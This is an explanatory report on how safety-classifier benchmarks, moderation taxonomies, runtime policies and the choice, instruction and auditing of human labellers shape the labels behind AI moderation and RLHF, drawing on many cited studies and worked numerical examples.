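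These labels follow from the written definitions, and the classifiers' actual scores might differ. OpenAI's two taxonomies differ on the first two sentences. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's 2026 taxonomy differ on whether the last two are harmful at all. If a benchmark used the labels in any one column, a classifier that perfectly applied another column would not get a perfect score.

### Whose categories the benchmark uses

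Markov and colleagues met this problem when they compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective API. The scores below are AUPRC.

| Test set and label | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's set: hate | 0.797 | 0.691 |
| Jigsaw: identity hate | 0.689 | 0.664 |
| Jigsaw: insult | 0.855 | 0.881 |
| Jigsaw: obscene | 0.835 | 0.950 |
| Jigsaw: toxic | 0.930 | 0.977 |
| TweetEval: hate | 0.647 | 0.596 |
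| Stormfront: hate | 0.905 | 0.875 |

OpenAI's classifier lost the comparison on four of Jigsaw's five labels, including threat, even though OpenAI had trained it on half of Jigsaw's training data. For three of those four, the team could only approximately match OpenAI's categories to Jigsaw's. OpenAI has no "toxic" category, for example, so the classifier lost partly because it was built to find different things.

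The hate labels allow a fairer comparison, because both systems have a category for hate. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on all four test sets, so it was probably better at detecting hate. But its lead was 0.11 on OpenAI's labels and only 0.02 to 0.05 on the others. Much of that extra lead may exist because the classifier and OpenAI's labels share the same definitions, although the test sets also contain different texts.

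Newer moderation models show similar reversals. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) compared them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a classifier finds most harmful texts and raises few false alarms. Google's ShieldGemma scored highest of any system on OpenAI's test set (0.814) and lowest on WildGuardTest (0.512). WildGuard, from the team that built WildGuardTest, scored 0.888 on that test and 0.724 on OpenAI's. The categories explain only part of these differences, since WildGuardTest also contains prompts designed to fool classifiers.

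A researcher can isolate the effect of the categories by keeping the model and the texts fixed and changing only the policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) had gpt-oss-20b judge the same texts under the MLCommons policy alone and under a fuller set that included OpenAI's policies. The fuller set raised accuracy from 80% to 85% on HarmBench and from 84% to 89% on JailJudge, but by only about a point on WildGuard's test. Accuracy here means agreement with the benchmarks' labels, so a higher score doesn't make the fuller set a better policy.

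The benchmarks' labels are open to dispute. *GLiGuard* attributes a substantial share of its model's apparent errors to labels that are ambiguous or arguably wrong. Developers have an interest in that conclusion, but other evidence supports it. When Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel difficult prompts from WildGuard's data, the new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of the prompts.

### Policies supplied at run time

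Developers could avoid the problems of fixed categories by writing their own. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, lets a developer change the categories by rewriting the policy, without collecting new labels or retraining the model. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. A developer could also change which groups the policy protects, so a chess club could add chess players.

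Changing a moderation policy can reverse many labels. One policy in *Alignment Inertia* (2026) allows slurs used without dehumanising intent, while another removes every slur. *Case as Judge* (2026) tests moderation on 50,000 social-media notes, 10,000 of which change label when the policy changes. The researchers built the dataset to study such changes, so the one-in-five rate does not estimate how often labels change in practice.

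This flexibility depends on the model applying the policy correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three versions of a policy. The model had to name every rule the conversation broke, and the table shows how often it named exactly the right set.

| Policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
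|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Rules rewritten with invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Exact agreement is a harsh test, because each conversation broke about six rules on average. In OpenAI's own test, which also required every policy's label to be right, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% and the internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. Judging one rule at a time largely solved the problem with exceptions, so gpt-oss-safeguard's main difficulty there was combining rules. Judging rules separately helped much less with invented concepts. The model probably relied on ideas of harm it had learned in training, which were no use when the policy defined harm in unfamiliar terms.

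Other experiments suggest that such learned ideas persist even when the policy uses ordinary words. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to find toxic texts, at first without a definition. Adding definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' errors. When the models received a definition from the wrong dataset, their answers shifted but their stated confidence did not fall, so a developer could not rely on low confidence to detect a mismatched policy. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow definitions better.

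Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models in September 2026 and found that two missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups. Giving them a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. One model also began to miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition left out. A definition may therefore do little to improve detection for a group it lists, and can worsen it for a group it omits.

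Models trained on a fixed taxonomy adapt worst to user-written policies. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard on two sets of cases that required judgement under such policies. The 4-billion-parameter version caught 27% of the violations in one set and 2% in the other. AdaGuard, which the team trained from Qwen3Guard to follow user-written policies, reached 89% accuracy on the team's own test and 72% on DynaBench. The larger version of DynaGuard, which comes from DynaBench's creators, scored 64% on the AdaGuard team's test and 80% on DynaBench. So even classifiers that accept any policy seem to do best on tests from their own developers.

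The person who writes the policy still has to draw the categories. OpenAI's user guide recommends stating which policy wins when two conflict, and its sample spam policy lowers the severity by one level when a case is unclear. The stricter policy in *Alignment Inertia* includes the rule "When in doubt, remove." A model's errors will lean towards leniency if it follows the spam policy's rule and towards removal if it follows the stricter one.

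Many developers will use an existing policy rather than write one from scratch. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, and SingGuard comes with a default taxonomy of more than 80 risk types that users can edit. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) adopted an existing taxonomy because a new one "could introduce its own biases and inconsistencies". That makes its results easier to compare with others', but it also inherits any bias in that taxonomy. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets users switch categories on and off and adjust the threshold with each request, which helps only if the category they need is already on the list.

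Older categories can also determine which texts reach a policy-reading model. Such models are slow and expensive, so in some areas OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out texts for Safety Reasoner. If a classifier misses a text because its category is too narrow, rewriting Safety Reasoner's policy won't help. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), the model instead starts by finding the relevant policy in an editable tree, then judges the case under it. It found the right place in the tree for 93% of test cases and risked judging the other 7% by the wrong rules.

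## Choosing the labellers

Two people can apply the same definition of hate to the same comment and reach different answers. If a developer hires more of one kind of person than another, its labels will shift, even when everyone works carefully under the same policy. Public information covers two workforces that contributed to ChatGPT or its forerunner: the contractors who trained InstructGPT, and a group of workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text.

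### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI found its InstructGPT labellers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful output. They had candidates flag sensitive texts, meaning those that could provoke strong negative feelings, and rank model answers by quality, then compared both sets of judgements with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers rated each reply from 1 to 7. Finally, the researchers asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. They said they relied on this question because the law prevented them from hiring contractors by demographic group. They chose labellers subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a writing score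 of 6.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 labellers later answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who gave a nationality, and Americans 17%. Almost three-quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and 89% had a university degree. None identified as Middle Eastern or Indigenous American. The published results don't cover politics or religion, which probably affect how someone judges a joke about abortion more than age does. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and the half of the team that didn't reply may have differed from those who did.

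OpenAI's labellers also changed between projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the 21 labellers who answered a similar survey were more likely to be White and American than the InstructGPT labellers. There is little reason to assume that the people who worked on ChatGPT before or after the InstructGPT group shared that group's leanings.

More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English. OpenAI generally told labellers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, but some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. A labeller who reads a Hungarian reply in translation may miss an insult that a Hungarian speaker would notice.

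### Screening for agreement with the developer

Many developers test whether candidates' judgements match their own. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes agreement with other labellers and with experts as two standard criteria. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says that labellers should be well educated and have excellent English, and that researchers sometimes select the labellers who agree with them most as "super raters".

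Such a test removes people who are careless or misread the task, but also people who understand it and hold different views. Suppose half the candidates share the researchers' view of contested texts and half don't. The test has 60 clear texts, on which everyone agrees with the researchers 95% of the time, and 40 contested ones, on which like-minded candidates agree 80% of the time and the others 30%. Like-minded candidates score 89% on average, and the others 69%. With a cutoff of 75%, nearly all the like-minded candidates pass, but only about one in 20 of the others. On contested texts, agreement with the researchers rises from 55% among the candidates to about 78% among those hired. The developer will probably see this as an improvement in quality, although those hired are no more careful than the candidates as a whole.

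OpenAI has some evidence that its screening mattered less than this. It hired a second group of labellers through the same companies without testing them, and they largely preferred the same models as the screened labellers did. The unscreened labellers also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time against 73%. But these figures are averages over mostly ordinary requests, and only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content. If screening had shifted judgements on those prompts by 20 percentage points, the overall average would have moved by only 1.4 points, within the margin of error.

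Ouyang and colleagues accept that the model was aligned partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered labellers' questions. They kept the team of labellers small to make that communication easier, and note that it was "clearly not representative" of the people the models would affect.

### The Kenyan workers

The other documented workforce labelled text for the detector that OpenAI built into ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, that OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing firm Sama in November 2021. About three dozen workers in Kenya worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to the detector and helped remove toxic text from training data.

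Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and read hundreds of pages of internal documents. Sama disputed several of the findings.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Available at any time |

The disagreement over quotas matters because a quota can affect the quality of the labels. A worker has about two minutes per passage at 250 passages a shift, and almost eight at 70. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000, and an average adult needs about four minutes to read 1,000 words. Under the higher quota, workers would have had to skim many of the long passages. Someone who skims is likely to react to alarming words and miss the context that makes a passage acceptable, or to miss harm that comes late in a long story. Both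 errors are systematic, because everyone under the same quota would tend to make them.

All four workers said the material had scarred them mentally, which is good evidence that the conditions were harsh. Long exposure might make people quicker to see harm, or it might numb them to milder cases. Nobody has published a comparison of these workers' labels with anyone else's, so there is no evidence of whether the exposure made their labels stricter or more lenient.

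Sama ended the work early and delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch. Perrigo could not determine whether other firms also labelled toxic text for OpenAI, which does not name its outsourcers, so the share of the detector's labels that came from Kenya is unknown.

Even less is known about the people who have labelled for OpenAI since. In its published documents on GPT-6 Astra, the company doesn't give the labellers' countries, languages or politics, or explain how it chose them. Evidence on how such traits affect labels has to come from studies of other people.

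### How attitudes change hate-speech labels

The best-known early study is *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). In two online experiments, people of varied backgrounds and politics rated the toxicity of posts that contained anti-Black language, African American English or swearing. Conservatives, and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A developer who hired mainly such people would get a classifier that missed abuse of Black people and flagged their ordinary posts.

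Politics can affect labels in less predictable ways. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 American crowd workers to look for misogyny in tweets sent to seven public figures. Each worker gave yes-or-no labels to 15 tweets, then classified another 15 as one of five types of hate speech or none. Three of the researchers, one an expert in discrimination and free-speech law, provided the reference labels.

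| Workers' politics | Agreed with experts, yes or no | Agreed with experts, five types | Marked as hate, five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (39) | 70% | 69% | 45% |
| Centre (23) | 58% | 53% | 62% |
| Right (47) | 63% | 54% | 68% |

When judging misogyny, right-leaning workers marked more tweets as hate than left-leaning workers did. The experts had marked 36%, so a worker who marked none would have agreed with them 64% of the time. The average centrist or right-leaning worker agreed with the experts less often than that in both tasks.

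Workers' personal attitudes were more strongly linked to their labels than most demographic traits were. Workers agreed less with the experts if they scored higher on moral integrity, the importance of acting on one's principles (correlation −0.61), or on benevolent sexism, a protective but condescending attitude to women (−0.47). Workers with high scores on either also marked more tweets as hate. Carelessness might explain part of this, if some workers said yes to both questionnaire items and tweets without much thought, though the team excluded nine people who failed attention checks.

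The researchers also interviewed nine other crowd workers, whose main motive was money. Several said they put the instructions ahead of their own opinions because a client can refuse to pay, but one worker with a long record on the platform felt free to take a personal stance. Insecure work may therefore suppress labellers' own biases and pull the labels towards the client's policy. Labellers have less to defer to when the instructions are vague. One worker said that if told only to "annotate hate speech", they would use their own idea of it.

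### Labellers' stereotypes and classifier errors

Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, tried to trace such biases from labellers to a trained classifier. They first asked 857 American adults, half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate the typical member of each of eight groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and communists, for warmth and competence. The participants then labelled 56 posts about those groups, chosen because earlier labellers had disagreed about them. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, participants marked about 3% more of the posts about it as hateful. Their warmth ratings made no significant difference.

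The team then examined a dataset of 27,665 posts that 18 trained research assistants had labelled. The assistants reversed the earlier pattern, applying more hate labels to posts about groups that society stereotypes as less competent. This may be because they were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training stressed the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups. But the dataset might contain more real hatred of those groups, whereas the first study used seven posts about each group, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the labellers from the effect of the posts.

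Finally, the researchers trained classifiers on the assistants' majority labels and counted false alarms. One type of classifier flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" and hardly any that mentioned "Buddhist". In general, false alarms were more common for groups that society stereotypes as cold or incompetent. This doesn't show that the labellers caused the errors. The team counted an error whenever a classifier's label differed from the labellers' majority label, and measured the stereotypes from word associations in Wikipedia, so the classifiers could have picked up the same associations from their pre-training text.

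### Inferring the rule each labeller applies

These studies used social-media posts, and people may judge a chatbot's replies differently. DICES-350, a dataset from 2023, contains 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The same 123 people rated the safety of the chatbot's replies in all 350 conversations, so differences between their ratings can't come from having read different texts. Safety experts supplied a reference label for each conversation.

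*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used DICES to find out why labellers disagree. It inferred each labeller's rule from the labels alone, because asking people for their reasons is expensive and people often explain their own decisions badly. Language models first drew up a list of factual features, such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject", and recorded which ones each conversation contained. For each labeller, a program then searched for a short rule that reproduced their labels, in the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is". Conversations count as safe by default, and features can only count towards "unsafe". Since all the rules draw on the same list of features, the researchers could compare them to find what one labeller objected to and another didn't.

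To check the method, the team told GPT-4o to label texts as though weapons were safe, and then as though drugs were safe. The inferred rules correctly showed which topic each version ignored. When five language models acted as ordinary labellers, the rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels. The rules therefore capture a labeller's main habits but don't predict many individual decisions.

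The method separated three causes of disagreement among the human raters in DICES. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because the user was abusive, even when the chatbot replied harmlessly. Others objected in cases the policy didn't clearly cover, such as when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The remaining differences seemed to reflect values. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly moved on to Mount Everest, most Millennials called the reply unsafe, but older raters were more likely to accept it. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough in another conversation, graduates considered the reply unsafe, but raters with no more than a high-school education did not.

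A developer should retrain labellers who disagree because they misread the task, rewrite the policy if it is unclear, and decide whose values to follow when labellers' values differ. A majority vote treats all three causes of disagreement as noise. For most demographic groups in the DICES dataset, there were rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a model on the majority's labels would leave out those objections.

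The method finds the rule, but a researcher still has to decide whether it's a mistake. A rater who marks a reply as unsafe because the user was abusive may have misread the instructions, or may believe a chatbot should object to abuse. Each of the two group examples also rests on a single conversation. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rule, which would make the policy more inclusive. But these rules can only mark more content as unsafe, so the model would also refuse more requests, including some that most people in every group consider harmless.

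### Why demographics predict so little

Other research suggests that a labeller's demographic traits hardly matter. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) combined about 220,000 human labels from five datasets of offensive and hateful language to study what predicts whether GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash will give a text the same label as a particular person. Gender and ethnicity explained almost nothing, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power. The figure rose to 0.213 when they added the difficulty of the text, how readily the person took offence, and how much the person agreed with others in their own group.

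Both models matched White labellers' average ratings better than Black labellers' in all five datasets. No other ethnic or gender difference held across all five. For GPT-4o mini, the gap in correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. Some of it may be noise, because Black people made up only 4% to 13% of the labellers in four of the datasets, and an average over fewer people is less reliable. In the fifth, where they made up a third, the gap was 0.08.

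Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, which tested three models on four labelling tasks. The chance that a model agreed with a member of any demographic group stayed between 46% and 55%, and the favoured group changed from one dataset to the next. How much people disagreed about a text predicted the model's agreement far better than demographic group did. Both studies measured agreement between people and language models, so they are only indirect evidence about how people's own labels differ. But an older study of human ratings, described by Hettiachchi and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Crowd workers from 50 countries differed in how hateful they found the same comments, but individuals differed more than countries did.

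Weak prediction for individuals is compatible with a large effect on a panel's label. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large, would call a certain comment harmful. Knowing a person's group then explains only 1% of the variation in individual labels:

0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01

Suppose each member of a stricter group has a 55% chance of labelling a comment harmful, and each member of a more lenient group has a 45% chance. If panels of 101 people decide by majority vote, a panel from the stricter group will label the comment harmful 84% of the time, and a panel from the more lenient group 16% of the time. Individual differences mostly cancel out within a panel, but the ten-point difference between the groups doesn't.

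The example concerns a borderline comment. If 95% of one group and 90% of the other object to a comment, any reasonable panel will label it harmful. Which group objects more may also vary by topic, as it did between anti-Black posts and misogynistic tweets, so a panel's overall rate of harm labels can look normal while it is too strict on one subject and too lenient on another. A developer looking for bias among its labellers therefore needs to compare groups on particular kinds of contested text, because an overall agreement rate would miss most of the bias.

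### Sampling and reweighting

The most direct correction is to recruit a panel that resembles the reference population. Survey companies can do this more easily than employers because, as OpenAI found, the law may not allow hiring by demographic group. A developer can instead keep its workforce and give more weight to labels from under-represented people.

Suppose a developer has 100 labellers, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, but the population it wants to represent is 40% A and 60% B. Each labeller's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the labellers.

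| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| "Harmful" votes | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Weight per vote | 0.5 | 3 | |
| Weighted "harmful" votes | 28 | 18 | 46 |

Without weights, 62% of the labellers call the comment harmful. Weighting lowers the figure to 46%, which changes the majority label, but it also increases random error. Each member of group B counts six times as much as a member of group A, so the 100 labellers give only as much information as 50 equally weighted ones would. The standard error rises from about 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points, so it is uncertain whether most of the population would call the comment harmful.

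Reweighting also assumes that the labellers from each group are typical of it, and screening can make that false. If the developer hired only those members of group B who agreed with its own stricter staff, 10 of the 20 might vote "harmful" instead of 6. The weighted figure would then be 58%, still on the wrong side of the threshold, but the developer would believe it had corrected the problem. Reweighting can't correct for a group that has no labellers. It also corrects only for recorded traits, so weighting the InstructGPT labels by age and nationality might have left a political bias untouched.

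A cheaper option is to have a language model answer as a member of the missing group. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o and Claude rated offensiveness and politeness differently when told a labeller's gender, race and age, although earlier studies had found no consistent effect. A change in the ratings shows only that the model associates opinions with a group. Those associations may be stereotypes, so a developer would still need real members of the group to check them.

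### Specialists and people who have experienced the harm

A representative panel is a poor choice when the label depends on a fact. A chemist can tell whether a reply contains a workable recipe for a toxin, but most people can't. When specialists judge whether a joke about a religion is hateful, however, they draw on their values as well as their knowledge. The 18 research assistants in the study by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had all passed a test on how to recognise hate speech, and their labels leaned the opposite way from the general public's. Their training alone doesn't justify treating their labels as the standard and the public's as biased.

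Labellers who belong to the group under attack may notice coded insults that others miss. They may also prevent false alarms, for instance by recognising that a post in African American English is friendly. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving a minority group's preferences more weight when a text disproportionately affects that group. A representative panel can't give them this extra weight, because a group that makes up 2% of the population would have about two votes on a panel of 101.

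The evidence that shared identity improves labels is mixed. In the study of misogynistic tweets, when the task was yes-or-no, women marked 42% of tweets as hate and men marked 31%, but the difference was not significant when they had to choose between types of hate. Women did not agree with the experts significantly more often than men did in either task. A developer that hires two women to represent women's views will mostly learn what those two think. It would need a larger group, and would be paying them to read abuse of people like themselves all day. Sama's workers were entitled to counselling, but the four who spoke to Perrigo said it hadn't helped.

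## Writing the instructions and checking the labels

The wording of the questions, the layout of the screen and the order of the tasks all affect the labels, whoever the labellers are. A developer can check the labels, but each kind of check misses some errors.

### How the question changes the label

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two ways of finding out whether something breaks a rule. Crowd workers judged four sets of 2,000 items each: photographs of clothes, meals and dogs, and short comments like those in online forums. One group read a rule and said whether each item broke it. Another group never saw the rule and said only which of three features each item had. The rule banned each of these features, so the researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of them. Twenty people judged every item under each method.

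In all four sets, people found more violations when asked about features than when asked about the rule directly. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothes and comments. It persisted when the researchers told people what sort of judgement the features were for. Models trained on the feature answers also flagged more violations than people who were asked about the rule directly. A developer that asks "Does this text insult a religious group?" may therefore get a stricter classifier than one that asks "Does this text break our policy on insulting religious groups?" The effect on moderation may be modest, though, since only 3.5% of the comments received significantly different labels under the two methods.

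The layout of the screen also affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to one of five layouts. Each group labeled the same 3,000 tweets using the same definitions.

| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
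| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The fourth layout produced a quarter more hate labels than the first. In the last two layouts, workers applied each label more often when it came first, and the team suspects that fatigue made the second batch of labels worse. Classifiers trained on the five sets of labels made somewhat different predictions. But they did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so they don't seem to have learned clearly different rules. None of the five percentages is the correct one. An auditor who uses the same screen as the labellers will probably reproduce its effect on the labels.

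The format in which annotators compare replies also affects their judgments. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies in two separate tasks, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 in one and choosing the better reply in the other. A student's scores and choices gave the same result, counting ties, only 60% of the time. Students mostly disagreed about different pairs in each format, so a developer that discards disputed pairs will discard different ones depending on the format.

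Some of this inconsistency would have occurred even if the format had stayed the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same reply in 68% of them. When the original preference was slight, they chose the same reply in only 17 of 29 cases, little better than chance.

### OpenAI's calibration sessions and audits

For its 2022 moderation classifier, OpenAI tried to leave labellers as little discretion as possible. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions forced labellers to rely on their own judgement, which produced inconsistent labels. The team therefore wrote detailed definitions and minimised overlap between the categories. It also held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous texts and cases where the outside labellers and OpenAI's auditors disagreed, then added examples and clarified the definitions.

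Calibration makes labels more consistent, but it can move them further from public opinion. Suppose 60% of labellers and 40% of the public consider a borderline joke hateful. OpenAI's auditors rule that it is, and after a calibration session 95% of labellers say so. The chance that two labellers agree rises from 52% to just over 90%, and accuracy under the policy rises from 60% to 95%. The gap between the labellers and the public also grows, from 20 percentage points to 55.

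OpenAI then audited the labels category by category. Random samples would have told it little, because harmful texts are rare. Only 0.17% of randomly sampled texts were hateful, so a labeller who never marked anything as hateful would have been right 99.8% of the time. Instead, the auditors relabelled 20 texts for each category. Ten were texts that labellers had marked as undesired, which helped reveal false alarms. The classifier had given the other ten a probability above 50%, and these helped reveal harmful texts that labellers had missed. The team summarised the result as an F1 score:

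F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose labellers marked 16 of the 20 texts as hateful. The auditors agree with 13 of those labels, reject three, and find two hateful texts that the labellers missed. The score is 26 / (26 + 3 + 2), or 0.84.

F1 measures how well the labellers' labels match the auditors', so a bias both groups share doesn't lower it. Suppose the policy counts every slur as hateful, including slurs that gay people use affectionately among themselves. If labellers and auditors both follow the policy, F1 will be 1, even if most gay readers consider half of the texts containing slurs harmless.

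F1 also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Five false alarms and no misses would have given the same 0.84 as three false alarms and two misses, although in the first case every error is a text wrongly labelled "hateful". The sample can also miss systematic errors. If labellers consistently overlook a coded insult, the classifier will probably learn to give it a low score, and texts containing it will then rarely enter either half of the audit.

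OpenAI's other check has a similar weakness. The team periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. Auditors checked some of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of those had wrong labels, labellers redid the whole flagged set. This is a good way to find stray mistakes, but when labellers make the same mistake throughout the data, both models learn it and their predictions match the wrong labels.

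A developer could make such audits more informative with little extra work by reporting false alarms and misses separately and including some texts that the classifier scored low. It could also give part of the sample to people outside the company who have not read the policy. If their labels differ from the auditors' mostly in one direction, the problem is more likely to be the policy than careless labelling.

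### Whether labellers have stable views

An audit compares labellers' judgements with the auditors', but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labellers often have no definite judgement to compare. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political questions correlated poorly over time. Some people answer without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

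Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for this in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They used a program to find pairs of near-identical prompts (with a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1) whose replies the same person had scored. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. However, about half of the 136 pairs had different replies, which may have deserved different scores.

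A robustness check on a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, using the same similarity cut-off, found a rate of 55%. The rate barely changed when the team loosened or tightened the cut-off. This pool may also have contained many different replies to the same prompt, so the 55% is weak evidence that people contradicted themselves.

Only 44 of the 136 pairs were exact repeats, with the same prompt, reply and chatbot. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misunderstandings or inattention, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They did this partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so a careless click on a greeting would also count as a non-attitude. Because they selected the 44 cases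 for inconsistency, the cases don't show how often people contradict themselves on exact repeats.

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the US rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity cut-off to 0.7. This gave them only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher judged that in three of these pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words.

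| Equivalent prompts about | Average ratings | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons across the three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction. The wording of the security question changed many people's ratings, but about equally up and down, so the averages hardly changed. Averaging over many labellers would remove most of that error, but not the 15-point gap between the reactor prompts. A critic could argue that these prompts make slightly different requests, since one asks for a rapid increase in reactivity and the other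 for maximum power.

The paper's most important claim for safety training is that less consistent labellers are also more lenient. To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. The less consistent half of the labellers rated harm about 13 points lower on average. The researchers also simulated panels of five labellers, and report that filtering out the less consistent ones changed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they report that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

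The difference in leniency may partly result from how the team measured consistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about weapons, two of which concern museum pieces. Someone who rates all five at 90 will look more consistent than someone who rates the museum prompts at 5 and the rest at 90. The second person's average is only 56, but they may have read the prompts more carefully.

The team tested whether labellers' demographics, politics, religion, social media use and psychological measures predicted who was inconsistent, and found at most small effects. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the problem by screening for such traits.

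Ghafouri and colleagues consider several other explanations. The simplest is inattention, but they report that inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks. They also accept that the problem may be less common in commercial training data, or may have little effect on the finished model. PluriHarms emphasises that models adapted to individual people predicted the same ratings significantly better than models of the consensus did. This would be hard to explain if most of the ratings were noise, though some people may still have no real opinion about some prompts.

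Nobody has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent labellers improves a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call the question open. Based on their figures, filtering would make the labels stricter. That would improve the labels if the consistent labellers are more accurate. But if they are only stricter, filtering would reduce random error and add systematic bias, and the chat model would refuse more requests.

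### Repeated items, reworded items and "no opinion"

The cheapest consistency check is to show labellers some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate a person's consistency reliably, but that seems optimistic. If someone's true consistency is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points. An estimate that rough can identify people who answer almost at random, but it can't rank the rest.

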